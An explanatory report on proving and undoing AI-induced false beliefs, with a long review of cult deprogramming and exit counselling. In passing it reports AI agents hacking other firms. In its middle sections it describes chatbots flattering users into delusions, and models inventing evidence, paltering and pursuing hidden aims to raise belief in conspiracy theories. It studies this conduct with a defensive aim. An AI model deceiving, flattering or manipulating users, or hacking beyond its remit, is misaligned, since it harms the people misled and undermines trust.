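
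Since 2 August, the Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine the companies that make them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Harmful manipulation is among the systemic risks that the new rules cover (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). But the first investigation to become public concerned hacking. According to reports in October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other firms (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

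In the United States, families and users have gone to court. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three lawsuits in October accusing OpenAI of negligence, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Another complaint, which CBS News covered in *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice*, alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment. These claims concern what a company built and what its chatbot said, so they don't depend on a general theory of mind control.

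The plaintiffs still have to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm, and illness can make this difficult. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes the case of a man with bipolar disorder who says he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and it drove him deeper into them. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a similar allegation about the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who later took her own life. The harm in these cases is far graver than in Ruth's, but as with her worry about the water, a court would have to separate what the person brought to the conversation from what the chatbot added.

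### Matching the proof to the response

Martin doesn't need a court's standard of proof for everything he might do. How sure he should be depends on which mistake would be worse, acting when the chatbot did nothing wrong or doing nothing when it did. If he can put rough numbers on both, he should act when:

probability that the accusation is true > harm of acting wrongly ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + harm of wrongly doing nothing)

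If wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act are equally harmful, the threshold for acting is 50%, roughly the ordinary standard in civil courts. The threshold rises to 90% if wrongly acting would do nine times as much harm as wrongly failing to act, and falls to 10% if it would do a ninth as much. These numbers are rough judgements, but they help explain why the responses below need such different evidence.

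| Response | Reasonable proof |
|---|---|
| Ruth checks her own beliefs | A suspicion, or simple curiosity |
| Martin raises a concern | A few specific changes or worrying replies |
| The company changes the chatbot for everyone | Tests showing that it flatters or deceives users |
| The company acts on Ruth's account | Human review of several conversations, and a chance for her to object |
| A court awards damages | Unlawful conduct, causation and loss, each more likely than not |
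| Someone overrides Ruth's wishes | Clear evidence of incapacity or serious danger |

Ruth can look up the 1994 report, or ask the chatbot to argue against her plan, with little effort or risk. Martin's conversation with her could be riskier, because wrongly telling her she has been brainwashed might damage their relationship and leave her relying more on the chatbot. He would do better to ask her about a particular reply than to make that claim.

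A company can reduce flattery for all its users without proving that the flattery changed anyone's mind, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its update. Acting on a single account needs more care, because most of the flags in the earlier screening example were wrong. A flag might justify gently reminding a user to check other sources, which would do little harm if the chatbot hadn't manipulated them, but it would not justify closing their account or telling their relatives.

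In a claim for damages, average effects from experiments can help if the people and chatbots studied were similar enough to Ruth and her chatbot. Some American courts have looked for a risk ratio above 2 as evidence that an exposure probably caused an illness, which matches the earlier formula for the probability of causation. Ruth would also need a loss that money can compensate. She would normally have to bring the claim herself, and Martin can't sue merely because he dislikes her decision.

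Proof of manipulation should never be enough on its own to override Ruth's wishes. In a 1977 case that the Supreme Court of California discusses in *Molko*, parents had obtained temporary legal control over their adult children to have them deprogrammed. An appeal court overturned the orders because the children were not "gravely disabled". Eleven years later, the *Molko* court explained that letting former members sue for fraud was different, because it forced no one into treatment.

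Modern laws on involuntary treatment also focus on the person's present condition. The US Supreme Court requires at least "clear and convincing" evidence before a state can commit someone to a mental hospital, the same standard Fishman had to meet to prove insanity. Under England's Mental Capacity Act, an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that someone is unable to decide. If Ruth understands the job offer and can weigh what the move would mean for her family, she is free to accept it, even if Martin proves that the chatbot flattered her into applying.

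## Correcting false beliefs that an AI induced

Even if a court made the company compensate Ruth, she would still have to decide whether to drink the water. If the chatbot gave her a false belief about it, the obvious remedy is to tell her that the chatbot misled her and rebut its false claims. When researchers did this with people whom an AI had misled a few minutes earlier, the correction more than reversed the change in their beliefs. But other experiments, some of them fifty years old, found that people often keep a belief after learning that it had no basis.

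### Misleading people and then correcting them

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each of them an AI that argued for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the AI was allowed to invent evidence.

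In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Conversations typically lasted about five minutes. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on average, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, so the AI misled people about as easily as it informed them. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them.

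Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then went through a correction. They read a notice saying that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood it. Then they talked to a second AI, an ordinary copy of GPT-4o. It had the whole earlier conversation and the first AI's secret instructions, and the researchers told it to find and rebut each false claim. The second experiment repeated all this, but used ordinary GPT-4o to mislead people too:

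| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including those who heard the case against | 1,092 | 814 |
| Rise in belief after the misleading conversation | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| Fall after the correction | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| Final belief compared with the start | 5.8 lower | 3.2 lower |

The rises include an adjustment for people's starting beliefs, so the columns don't add up exactly. Some individual changes were much larger. One participant in the second experiment, who was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, went from 49 to 99 and then down to 10.

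### How far the result applies to Ruth

This is good evidence that an AI can talk people out of a false belief that another AI has just talked them into. But the participants had held their new beliefs for only a few minutes and had not acted on them. Ruth has believed for months that the water is unsafe, has stopped drinking it and has defended her belief to Martin.

It isn't clear whether the correction lasted even for the participants, because Costello's team took all three ratings in one session and report no follow-up. The closest evidence comes from experiments published in 2024, in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories that people already believed. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) notes that the effect was much the same two months later, whereas the political persuasion in earlier experiments mostly faded within a month. So the effect of a factual rebuttal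 can last, but those people hadn't just heard an AI argue for the conspiracy theories.

The experiments also had no comparison group for the correction, because leaving some people misled would have been unethical. We therefore can't tell how much of the fall came from the notice and how much from the rebuttal. Some of it might have come from embarrassment, since a person who has just confirmed that an AI probably fooled them has a reason to give a low rating, whatever they privately think.

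The first conversation had also made people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories that it hadn't covered. The researchers measured this effect only before the correction, so they couldn't tell whether the correction reversed it. Ruth, for example, might stop worrying about the water but still distrust the people who test it.

Finally, people could check most of these claims, and fact-checking software rated 91% of the participants' theories false. Ruth's new ranking of career over family, by contrast, contains no false claim to rebut.

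### Why overshoot is not restoration

A correction overshoots when it moves someone past their starting point. Two AIs, one after the other, shifted the opinion of the participant who began at 49. The second left them at 10, further from their original view than many people would move in years.

The overshoot happened because the second AI both withdrew the false claims and gave people arguments against the theory. Such arguments lower belief even in people who were never misled. For a theory about secret spraying, ending at 10 is an improvement on 49. In the fourth experiment, everyone received the correction, including people whom the first AI had argued out of a theory, and those people's belief stayed low. If the correction had only restored old opinions, their belief would have risen again.

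But overshoot can do harm. Suppose Ruth's confidence that the water was safe was only 80 in the spring, because she knew her street had some old lead pipes. The chatbot lowered it to 50, and a one-sided correction raises it to 95. She may now ignore a genuine warning about the pipes. Martin wanted her to stop worrying, so he might think the correction had worked.

Overshoot can also hide a false belief's remaining influence. In the first experiment, people who heard only the case against a theory ended 12.1 points below their starting point, while those whom an AI had misled and then corrected ended 5.8 points below theirs. In the second experiment, the figures were 12.9 and 3.2. Some of the misleading conversation's effect may therefore have remained after the correction. This comparison is rough because the second AI rebutted particular claims instead of making the best case against the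 theory. A better test would give the same rebuttals to people who had never heard the false claims.

### What makes a rebuttal work

Ruth is probably more like someone who already believes a conspiracy theory than someone undecided about one. Costello, Pennycook and Rand studied 2,193 believers, whose confidence in their chosen theory averaged about 81 out of 100. In one of their two experiments, a conversation with an AI that argued against the theory lowered belief from 80.5 to 65.9. A conversation about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, lowered it by only 1.4 points, so regression to the mean can't explain much of the fall. That is a large effect for one conversation, but only 23% of the people who began above 50 ended below it.

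The other experiment varied the conversation to find out why it worked:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

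Only the last version was clearly worse than the standard one, although the experiment could easily have missed differences of less than six points. Without facts, the AI told stories and appealed to people's feelings, which did little to change their minds.

Martin may not need an AI to deliver the correction. A single written message that answered the person's own reasons kept about 79% of the full conversation's effect. In Boissin, Costello and colleagues' *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), the AI's arguments worked about as well when participants believed they were talking to a human expert. Martin may be less convincing than an expert because he is Ruth's brother and already part of the argument, but he can still send her a well-researched letter.

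Anyone using a second AI to correct false beliefs should also consider whether the person will trust it after learning that the first one misled them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. When people first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party, the correction changed their minds 28% less. Most of the effect remained, so distrust of the source weakens a correction but doesn't make it impossible.

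### Requiring the AI to tell the truth

Factual claims persuade people whether or not they are true, because few people can check them during a conversation. In their third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues therefore told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for conspiracy theories, the share of its checkable claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and it raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. It remained almost as persuasive when arguing against the theories, lowering belief by 11.0 points.

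Part of the improvement came from the AI not following its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote one, it still had 64% of the effect that ordinary GPT-4o had in the second experiment. It did this by paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression.

Developers can build a similar restriction into a model. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 was instructed to promote conspiracy theories but mostly argued against them, and it lowered belief in them by 14.0 points. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

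Paltering makes correction harder because a fact-checker may find no false statements. Suppose the chatbot truthfully told Ruth that lead harms children and that her town has old pipes, but never mentioned that recent tests had found no lead in her water. Martin couldn't correct her by rebutting these claims, so he would have to show her the tests.

### Beliefs that survive the loss of their evidence

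A researcher who misleads people in an experiment normally debriefs them afterwards, explaining what was false. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested whether this works. In two experiments, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates, they told participants that they had done well or badly at an unfamiliar task, then explained that they had chosen these results at random beforehand. Participants told they had done well still tended to think they were good at the task, and those told they had done badly still tended to think they were bad at it. Observers who watched the whole procedure, including the debriefing, also kept their false impressions.

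Ruth faces a similar problem if her chatbot spent weeks telling her that she had extraordinary talent. She might accept that it praises everyone and still keep her raised opinion of herself. One reason may be that people find their own support for what they hear. In Anderson, Lepper and Ross's *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), participants read two case studies suggesting that people who take risks make either better or worse firefighters. Some also wrote an explanation of why this might be so. Participants tended to keep their beliefs even after learning that the researchers had invented the cases, and the results suggest that explaining a belief helps to preserve it. Once Ruth has remembered three old successes that fit the chatbot's praise, her opinion of herself no longer depends on that praise.

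People can also keep relying on a false claim about an event after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect* describes an experiment by Johnson and Seifert in which people read a series of statements about a warehouse fire. An early statement implied that someone had stored flammable materials carelessly, and a later one corrected it. Many people still relied on the careless storage when answering questions about the fire, even if they remembered the correction. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* notes that corrections usually reduce reliance on a false claim but often leave it higher than among people who never read the claim.

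The effect doesn't always occur. *Did he or didn’t he* (2025) describes three experiments in which people read something bad about a person and then learned it was false. One found a small lasting influence and the other two found none. If the chatbot told Ruth something untrue about Martin, that may be easier to correct than a claim explaining why the water is dangerous.

### When telling people about the bias does nothing

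A worrying recent result for corrections comes from research on AI writing assistants. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools, some with an assistant that suggested phrases in favour of the tests as they typed. The attitudes of people who had the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect.

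For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the attitudes of 1,097 participants weeks before the participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and debriefed others straight afterwards. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift in attitudes.

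Three differences may explain why this debriefing failed when the correction of conspiracy theories succeeded. The debriefing only told people that the suggestions were biased, whereas the second AI in the conspiracy experiments also answered particular claims. The participants had also written the arguments into their own essays, which may have had the same effect as explaining the firefighter cases. And someone who has moved towards supporting the death penalty hasn't necessarily accepted anything false. No experiment has tested these differences separately, but Martin shouldn't expect much from only telling Ruth that her chatbot was biased.

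*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) also found that disclosure had little effect on shoppers' choices. In its experiment, 2,012 people chose an e-book using a search page or a chatbot. When the chatbot tried to sell particular books, 61% of people picked one of them, compared with 22% using the search page. Participants could then keep their book or trade it for a dollar, and roughly a third kept the book. After learning which books the chatbot had been promoting, only about 5% of participants switched to the dollar. This is weaker evidence of a surviving false belief, because people may have kept the book because they liked it.

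Warnings sometimes help, especially during the conversation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade reduced the chatbot's effect by 6.7 points out of 100. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Half of them saw labels that named the chatbot's tactics and explained how they worked. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 for everyone else. The researchers told everyone about the hidden aim afterwards but didn't ask them to rate the belief again, so the study doesn't show whether this late explanation reversed the 15.3-point shift.

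### A procedure for correcting Ruth's belief

Suppose Martin has confirmed that the chatbot invented the 1994 report on the town's pipes, and that the water is safe. The evidence suggests the following procedure, although no experiment has tested it as a whole.

1. **Tell Ruth what was false.** Martin should say that the report doesn't exist and show her where the chatbot cited it. She is entitled to know this, but the writing-assistant experiment suggests that disclosure alone may not change her mind.

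2. **Rebut each claim she relied on.** This step has the best evidence behind it. Martin should ask for her reasons first, because the most important one may not be in the transcripts. He needn't avoid repeating the false claims. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026) found that corrections worked better when they explicitly reminded people of the original claim.

3. **Give her the true explanation.** If Ruth began to worry because the water looked brown, she needs to know why it was brown. Otherwise the invented report may remain the only explanation she has. In the conspiracy experiments, belief fell further when the AI relied more on rebuttals that combined contrary evidence with other explanations. That is only a correlation, but Johnson and Seifert also found that people relied less on a false cause when the correction gave them a different one.

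4. **Explain how the influence worked.** Martin could show Ruth that the chatbot became more certain each time she sounded worried, and explain that people often keep a belief after losing the evidence for it. When Ross and colleagues added this kind of explanation to their debriefing, it generally removed participants' false beliefs about their own ability. The labels in Smith and colleagues' experiment also helped, but they came from the chatbot's own record of the tactics it was using, which Martin doesn't have. When the researchers tried software that had only the text, it hardly agreed with human judges at all.

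5. **Measure again after several weeks.** None of the experiments that corrected an AI-induced belief did this, so it is a precaution, not a step with evidence of its own. Ruth should answer the same set of questions at two sittings before the correction, to limit regression to the mean, and again about a month and three months afterwards.

Martin's later questions should cover more than whether the water is safe, because people in the warehouse experiment could remember the correction and still rely on the false claim when they answered other questions. He could ask whether Ruth would let the children drink from the tap at a friend's house, or what she thinks caused a neighbour's stomach trouble. He could also ask what she would do if the water company issued a warning tomorrow. If she says she would ignore it, the correction has gone too far.

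## What deprogramming and exit counselling achieved

Martin's correction depends on Ruth agreeing to listen. In the 1970s and 1980s, many American parents believed that a son or daughter in a new religion would never listen willingly, so they hired deprogrammers to use force. Exit counsellors later tried to do the same with the person's consent. Their combined record is the nearest precedent for undoing an alleged manipulation. Both groups reported success with most of the people they worked with, but nobody measured how many would have left their religion anyway.

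### What deprogrammers did

Ted Patrick, who worked on community relations for Governor Ronald Reagan in California, coined the word "deprogramming" in 1971, after members of a group called the Children of God had tried to convert his son and nephew. He concluded that such groups programmed people and that only force could break the programming. *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* (Kent and Szimhart, 2002) describes his methods and those of his successors. Kent is a sociologist. Szimhart worked on more than 300 cases as a deprogrammer and exit counsellor, and estimates that fewer than 10% involved force. He has first-hand knowledge of the work but is also defending his own profession.

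A forced deprogramming usually began with relatives or hired men grabbing the member and driving him to a house or motel. They kept him there and restrained him if he fought or tried to run. Then a team that often included former members argued with him for days. One of Patrick's associates divided the argument into five stages. The team first attacked the leader's authority, then pointed out contradictions between the group's ideals and its conduct. The member was then supposed to start doubting, and the team encouraged him to voice his own complaints. By the end, he was meant to think like an opponent of the group. Some deprogrammers also burned pictures of the leader, hoping to shock the member into thinking.

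Nobody counted how often deprogrammers used violence, and some of the evidence for it was fake. A fake manual that circulated in several countries in 1976 and 1977 told deprogrammers to starve their captives, keep them awake and have sex with them. The American Civil Liberties Union received it as a factual account before passing a resolution against deprogramming. Kent and Szimhart cite evidence linking the manual to the Church of Scientology, whose members were among the deprogrammers' targets.

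In what may be the only academic study of a deprogramming, the psychologist Steve Dubrow-Eichel spent five days watching a team work on a 22-year-old Hare Krishna member. The team briefly used force at the start, but he saw no coercion after that and surprisingly little confrontation. This was a single case, and he already sympathised with the team's aims, so the study can't show what usually happened.

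### Why most practitioners gave up force

Abducting an adult is a crime, whatever the parents' reasons. For a few years, some parents got around this by having a judge make them their adult child's temporary guardian. One foundation in Arizona extracted more than 70 people in little over a year, mostly using these guardianship orders. After the 1977 appeal ruling in California, judges elsewhere became more reluctant to grant them.

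Practitioners had other reasons to give up force. Some had trained as psychologists or social workers and would have risked their careers by taking part in a kidnapping. They had also found that conversation often worked about as well as force and did less damage to the family when it failed. By 1989, forced deprogrammings were rare.

The case of Jason Scott ended forced deprogramming. In January 1991, his mother wanted him to leave a United Pentecostal congregation near Seattle. The deprogrammer Rick Ross had already persuaded her two younger sons to leave, which was legal because they were minors, but Jason was 18. Phoenix New Times' *Cult Expert Must Pay* reports that three men handcuffed him, put tape over his mouth and drove him for more than two hours to a rented beach house. The Seattle Times' *Supreme Court Rules Against Anti-Cult Network* (1999) reports that they held him for five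 days, until he escaped by pretending they had convinced him.

A criminal jury acquitted Ross, but Scott sued, with help from a lawyer for the Church of Scientology. On 29 September 1995, a civil jury awarded Scott $4.8 million. His lawyer told Christianity Today that this was the largest award ever against a deprogrammer. Scott later settled with Ross for $5,000 and 200 hours of Ross's professional services.

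The jury also ordered the Cult Awareness Network, a national organisation that advised worried families, to pay $1,087,500, because one of its unpaid volunteers had given Scott's mother Ross's name. The network went bankrupt. When the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case (*Scott v. Ross*, 1998), seven judges dissented, pointing out that the network had not known about the abduction and had a policy against illegal deprogramming. The US Supreme Court left the award in place the following year.

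Kent and Szimhart think the verdict almost certainly ended illegal deprogramming in North America. It probably made the remaining practitioners stop, but most of the move away from force had happened before Scott sued.

### How exit counselling works

Exit counsellors differ in their methods, but a typical case runs as follows:

1. A relative contacts a counsellor, who asks how the person has changed since joining the group. If there is no evidence of harm, the counsellor goes no further.
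2. The counsellor researches the group, then spends two days or more teaching the family about it and preparing them for the meeting.
3. The family asks the person to take part. Sometimes she has agreed in advance, and sometimes the family tells her just before the counsellors arrive.
4. For up to three or four days, the counsellors go through documents and recordings with her and discuss her doubts. A former member of the same group often helps. She can end the conversation whenever she likes.
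5. If she decides to leave, the counsellors help her plan what to do next, which may include one to three weeks at a residential centre. If she decides to stay, they accept it.

In 2002 this typically cost $500 to $750 per counsellor per day, before expenses. Szimhart and a colleague worked on one such case in 1993 for Rick Larsen, an Australian. His wife of more than 20 years had joined a small group called Extra-Terrestrial Earth Mission, changed her name to Xanthe and moved more than 2,000 miles away. She left the group after the counselling, and the couple wrote a book about it.

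Some objections remain even when the method is called voluntary. Kent and Szimhart say that it involves no pressure or coercive manipulation, but they also describe covert versions, in which a counsellor pretends to meet the member by chance at a social event and steers the conversation to the group. This deceives the member, even though she can walk away. Some counsellors have also held sessions in remote cabins that were very difficult to leave.

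The first step also has a weakness, because it relies on the family to describe how the person has changed, usually from memory and when the family is already alarmed. A counsellor who asked Martin about Ruth would hear his account of her before she could give her own.

### What the success rates count

The psychologist Michael Langone made the first systematic attempt to find out how often deprogramming failed. In 1982, he printed a questionnaire in a newspaper for people worried about cults. Its readers included an estimated 1,500 parents of cult members. The 94 replies, which he analysed in a 1984 publication, described 62 forced deprogrammings that took 8.5 days on average. In 39 of the 62 cases the person left the group, and in 23 the person went back. Six of those 23 left later without further force. The success rate was therefore 63%, or 73% if those six departures are also attributed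 to deprogramming.

Two smaller counts gave similar results. In an informal tally in Montreal, 8 of 23 people returned to their group after deprogramming. A counselling service in Philadelphia followed its own 19 cases from 1983 and 1984. It could determine the outcome in 15, and classed 10 as definitely or probably successful.

| Source | Cases with a known outcome | Successes | Rate | Range that chance allows |
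|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langone's survey | 62 | 39 | 63% | 50–74% |
| Montreal tally | 23 | 15 | 65% | 45–81% |
| Philadelphia service | 15 | 10 | 67% | 42–85% |

The approximate 95% ranges in the last column are calculated as if the cases were a random sample, which they weren't. Only about 6% of the parents who received the newspaper replied to Langone. Ten of the 62 deprogrammings had led to lawsuits, which he thought was far above the usual share, so parents who had been to court may have been more likely to reply. Parents whose child had come home may also have been more likely to reply, and nobody knows which kind of parent the survey missed most.

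The Philadelphia figure doesn't measure any single treatment, because some of the 19 cases involved forced deprogramming and others involved exit counselling, family counselling or ordinary psychotherapy. The service also counted a case as a success if the main problem turned out to be something other than the group and the person acted on it, for instance by entering a drug clinic. One of its failures was a woman who had just been through a voluntary deprogramming but stayed in the group after her boyfriend, who was also a member, gave her an engagement ring.

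Practitioners claimed higher success rates, of 75% to 85%. But they were counting their own cases, and they might have lost touch with people who later went back to their groups. They could also be fooled, as Jason Scott's captors would have been if they had recorded a success on the day he pretended to agree with them.

A much larger survey looks like evidence that deprogramming helped people recover. Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, who had written a book about sudden personality changes, questioned more than 400 former members of 48 groups. Kent and Szimhart report that 71% had been deprogrammed and about 40% had been abducted. Those who had been deprogrammed said they needed an average of 14 months to recover, compared with 24 months for the others, and reported fewer than half as many long-term effects.

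But that survey included only people who had left their groups. People whose deprogramming had failed were back in their groups and couldn't take part, so the survey compared deprogramming's successes with everyone who had left in other ways. People who left alone might also have had less help from their families afterwards, which could have slowed their recovery regardless of why they left.

For *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* (1979), Ungerleider and Wellisch interviewed and tested 50 people who had contacted them about deprogramming, including some for whom it had failed. Some were members who feared it, some had gone back to their group after it, some had left because of it and some had left without it. The four sets of people differed in how long they had been members, how strongly they had resisted and whether their parents were still married.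 So the outcome may have depended partly on the member and the family, and a deprogrammer who accepted only promising cases could have had a high success rate without being especially skilled.

### How many would have left anyway

Most people who join new religions leave them, as Barker also found in research on the Unification Church. According to the British sociologist James Beckford, about 75% of people who joined the same church in Britain left within a year. The psychiatrist Saul Levine followed more than 800 people who had joined controversial groups, and over 80% left within two years, according to Lewis (2009), in *Adidam, Controversy, and Former Members*. Some critics have compared such figures with the 63% for deprogramming and concluded that deprogramming was worse than doing nothing.

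That comparison is wrong, because the percentages describe different groups of people. Beckford's figure counts people from the day they joined, and many recruits leave within weeks. By the time parents had learned what had happened, become alarmed, found a deprogrammer and raised the money, many of those early leavers had already gone.

An invented group shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that 100 people join every year, 75 of them leave after about four months, and the other 25 stay for ten years. At any moment the group has about 25 short-stay members and 250 long-stay ones. Three-quarters of its recruits leave within a year, which matches Beckford's finding. But only about 18% of its current members, the people whose parents might be looking for a deprogrammer, will leave within the next year.

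The error can also run the other way. Parents may have acted when a child telephoned home sounding unhappy, and Langone himself suggested that some deprogrammers had seized people who were about to leave anyway. The right comparison is with the same 62 people, over the same period, if no one had seized them. No one can observe that, but it is possible to work out what the 63% would mean under different assumptions:

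| Share who would have left anyway | Effect of deprogramming | Extra people out of the group, of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +53 points | 33 more |
| 30% | +33 points | 20 more |
| 50% | +13 points | 8 more |
| 63% | none | none |
| 75% | −12 points | 7 or 8 fewer |

The survey is compatible with every row of the table. If the first row is correct, deprogramming was one of the most effective known ways of changing a person's life in a week, but if the last row is correct, it kept people in groups they would otherwise have left, perhaps by making them angry with their parents.

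Langone's replies include a rough comparison group of about 30 children who had never been through a forced deprogramming. Of these, 16 had left their groups, or about half. This suggests that forced deprogramming raised the share who left by roughly 13 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. But the comparison is biased against deprogramming, because a child who left after three months never needed it and still counts as having left without it. Children still in their groups had been members for almost seven years on average, and those who had left had been members for a little over two.

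The result also depends on when someone checks. Suppose deprogramming gets a woman out of a group in a week, and she would have left by herself 18 months later. A week after the deprogramming, it seems to have worked perfectly. Two years later, she would have been out either way, although deprogramming got her out 18 months sooner. A better measure than the success rate would be how much longer people stayed in the group with and without the intervention.

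Researchers could have tested exit counselling properly with a waiting list, as they often do for psychotherapy. They would randomly assign families to get a counsellor immediately or wait six months, then compare how many members had left by the end of the wait. If 63% left with counselling and 30% without it, about 30 families in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If 50% left without it, the trial would need about 225 in each group. The need for so many families may help explain why no randomised trial seems to exist, since Kent and Szimhart thought that North America had no more than half a dozen full-time exit counsellors in 2002. They write that "scholars simply do not know with certainty" what makes an intervention succeed.

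Programmes that try to draw people away from violent extremism have a similar problem. Governments tend to judge them by how few participants reoffend, often without comparing participants with similar people who received no help.

### Recovery after leaving

The best data on what happened to people afterwards come from Wellspring, a residential centre in Ohio for those who had already left a group. Its clients spent about two weeks there, with four to six hours a day of counselling and workshops on how groups influence their members. Martin, Langone and colleagues (1992) gave 111 clients a standard psychiatric questionnaire when they arrived and tested 66 of them again about six months after they left. On each of its scales, a score of 75 or more suggests a disorder:

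| Scale | Average on arrival | Average six months later | Share scoring 75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on others | 72 | 52 | fell from 58% to 28% |
| Anxiety | 74 | 59 | fell from 52% to 27% |
| Lasting low mood | 69 | 55 | fell from 48% to 25% |

These are large improvements, but the follow-up had no untreated group, so some of the fall may be regression to the mean. Most people also feel better six months after a major upheaval than during it.

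Martin and colleagues argue that the fall in dependence is evidence about the groups as well as the treatment. Real personality traits seldom change so much after two weeks of counselling, so they think the groups had made people dependent. That is possible, but leaving a group that organised your whole life might make anyone dependent for a while, and the dependence might pass without treatment. Their own data weakly support this explanation. They also tested 13 former members at a conference, most of whom had left without any intervention, and those who had been out longest tended to score lower on dependence.

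Average scores wouldn't show whether a particular client had recovered. The dependence scores had a standard deviation of 27, so if the scale's reliability is 0.7, a single client's score would have to fall by about 41 points, twice the average improvement, to count as a reliable change.

### How former members describe their past

Researchers also studied former members to find out what the groups had done to them, but their accounts depended strongly on how they had left. The social psychologist Trudy Solomon surveyed former members of the Unification Church. She found that those who had been through forced deprogramming and stayed in touch with anti-cult organisations were much more negative about the church and more likely to say it had used mind control. Lewis (1986), in *Reconstructing the “Cult” Experience*, found the same pattern among 154 former members of several groups.

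People who had left by choice described their experience differently. The sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 of them, from three well-known groups, and asked them to pick a phrase for how they felt about having been members. Two-thirds chose "wiser for the experience", and only 9% said the group had duped or brainwashed them. *Leaving Cults* (1991), a review of his book, quotes him as finding an "almost complete absence of brainwashing accusations".

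Lewis concludes that exit counselling is itself indoctrination. He argues that counsellors teach people to see their past as manipulation, then cite those people's testimony as proof that it happened. The testimony could be sincere whether or not it is accurate, since someone who now believes that a group deceived her may remember feeling trapped at the time even if she did not.

Martin and colleagues reply that counselling may make people aware of things that really happened. A recruit who doesn't know that her group deliberately hid its name from outsiders can't complain about it. They also suggest that former members who still liked their group would avoid its critics, which would produce the same pattern even if counselling changed nobody's mind. "Wiser for the experience" is also a comfortable answer for someone who spent three years in a group. Wright noticed that a few of the people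 who chose it clearly regretted joining and had only found something good in a mistake.

Forced deprogramming complicates these surveys further. Members who found the deprogrammers unconvincing usually went back to the group, so Solomon and Lewis couldn't survey them as former members. The deprogrammed people they could survey had accepted the deprogrammers' account, which would make them more negative about the group than the average person who went through the procedure.

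Beckford's interviews count against the simplest version of both readings. Former members of the Unification Church who had left without deprogramming were less hostile to it than those who had been deprogrammed. But they still described guilt, shame, nightmares and months of listlessness, which deprogrammers can't have taught them. They had mostly left because they were tired, badly fed, homesick or frightened, rather than because they had stopped believing, so their distress doesn't show that the church had controlled their beliefs.

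Biased samples are a problem here too. Langone, in *Research on Destructive Cults*, accepts that samples found through organisations critical of cults contain more people who have been through deprogramming or exit counselling. Lewis stresses this flaw, but his own 2009 study is biased the other way. He found former members of the group Adidam by asking current members he knew for their addresses. Most of the 33 people who replied were positive about their time in the group, as one would expect of people recommended by friends who were still members.

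A fairer test would be to show former members a list of tactics, some that records show their group used and some that it didn't, and ask them before and after counselling which ones the group had used. If counselling helps people see what happened, they should recognise more of the real tactics afterwards without accepting more of the false ones. If it only teaches them a story about what happened, they should accept more of both. Nobody seems to have done this with former members of religious groups, which rarely kept the necessary records.

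Ruth's transcripts are such a record, so Martin can use them to check what she says about the chatbot's replies. But if he persuades her that it manipulated her, her new account will partly repeat his own argument, and he shouldn't treat it as independent evidence.

### Reported harms and the practitioners' replies

Failed deprogrammings could make things worse. Many groups taught their members to expect persecution, and an abduction seemed to prove the groups right. Kent and Szimhart report that people who escaped often went back to their group more committed. One parent told Langone that her son's group had treated him like a hero for resisting. Seven parents in the survey thought deprogramming had done more harm than leaving the child in the group would have, mostly because it had damaged their relationship with the child.

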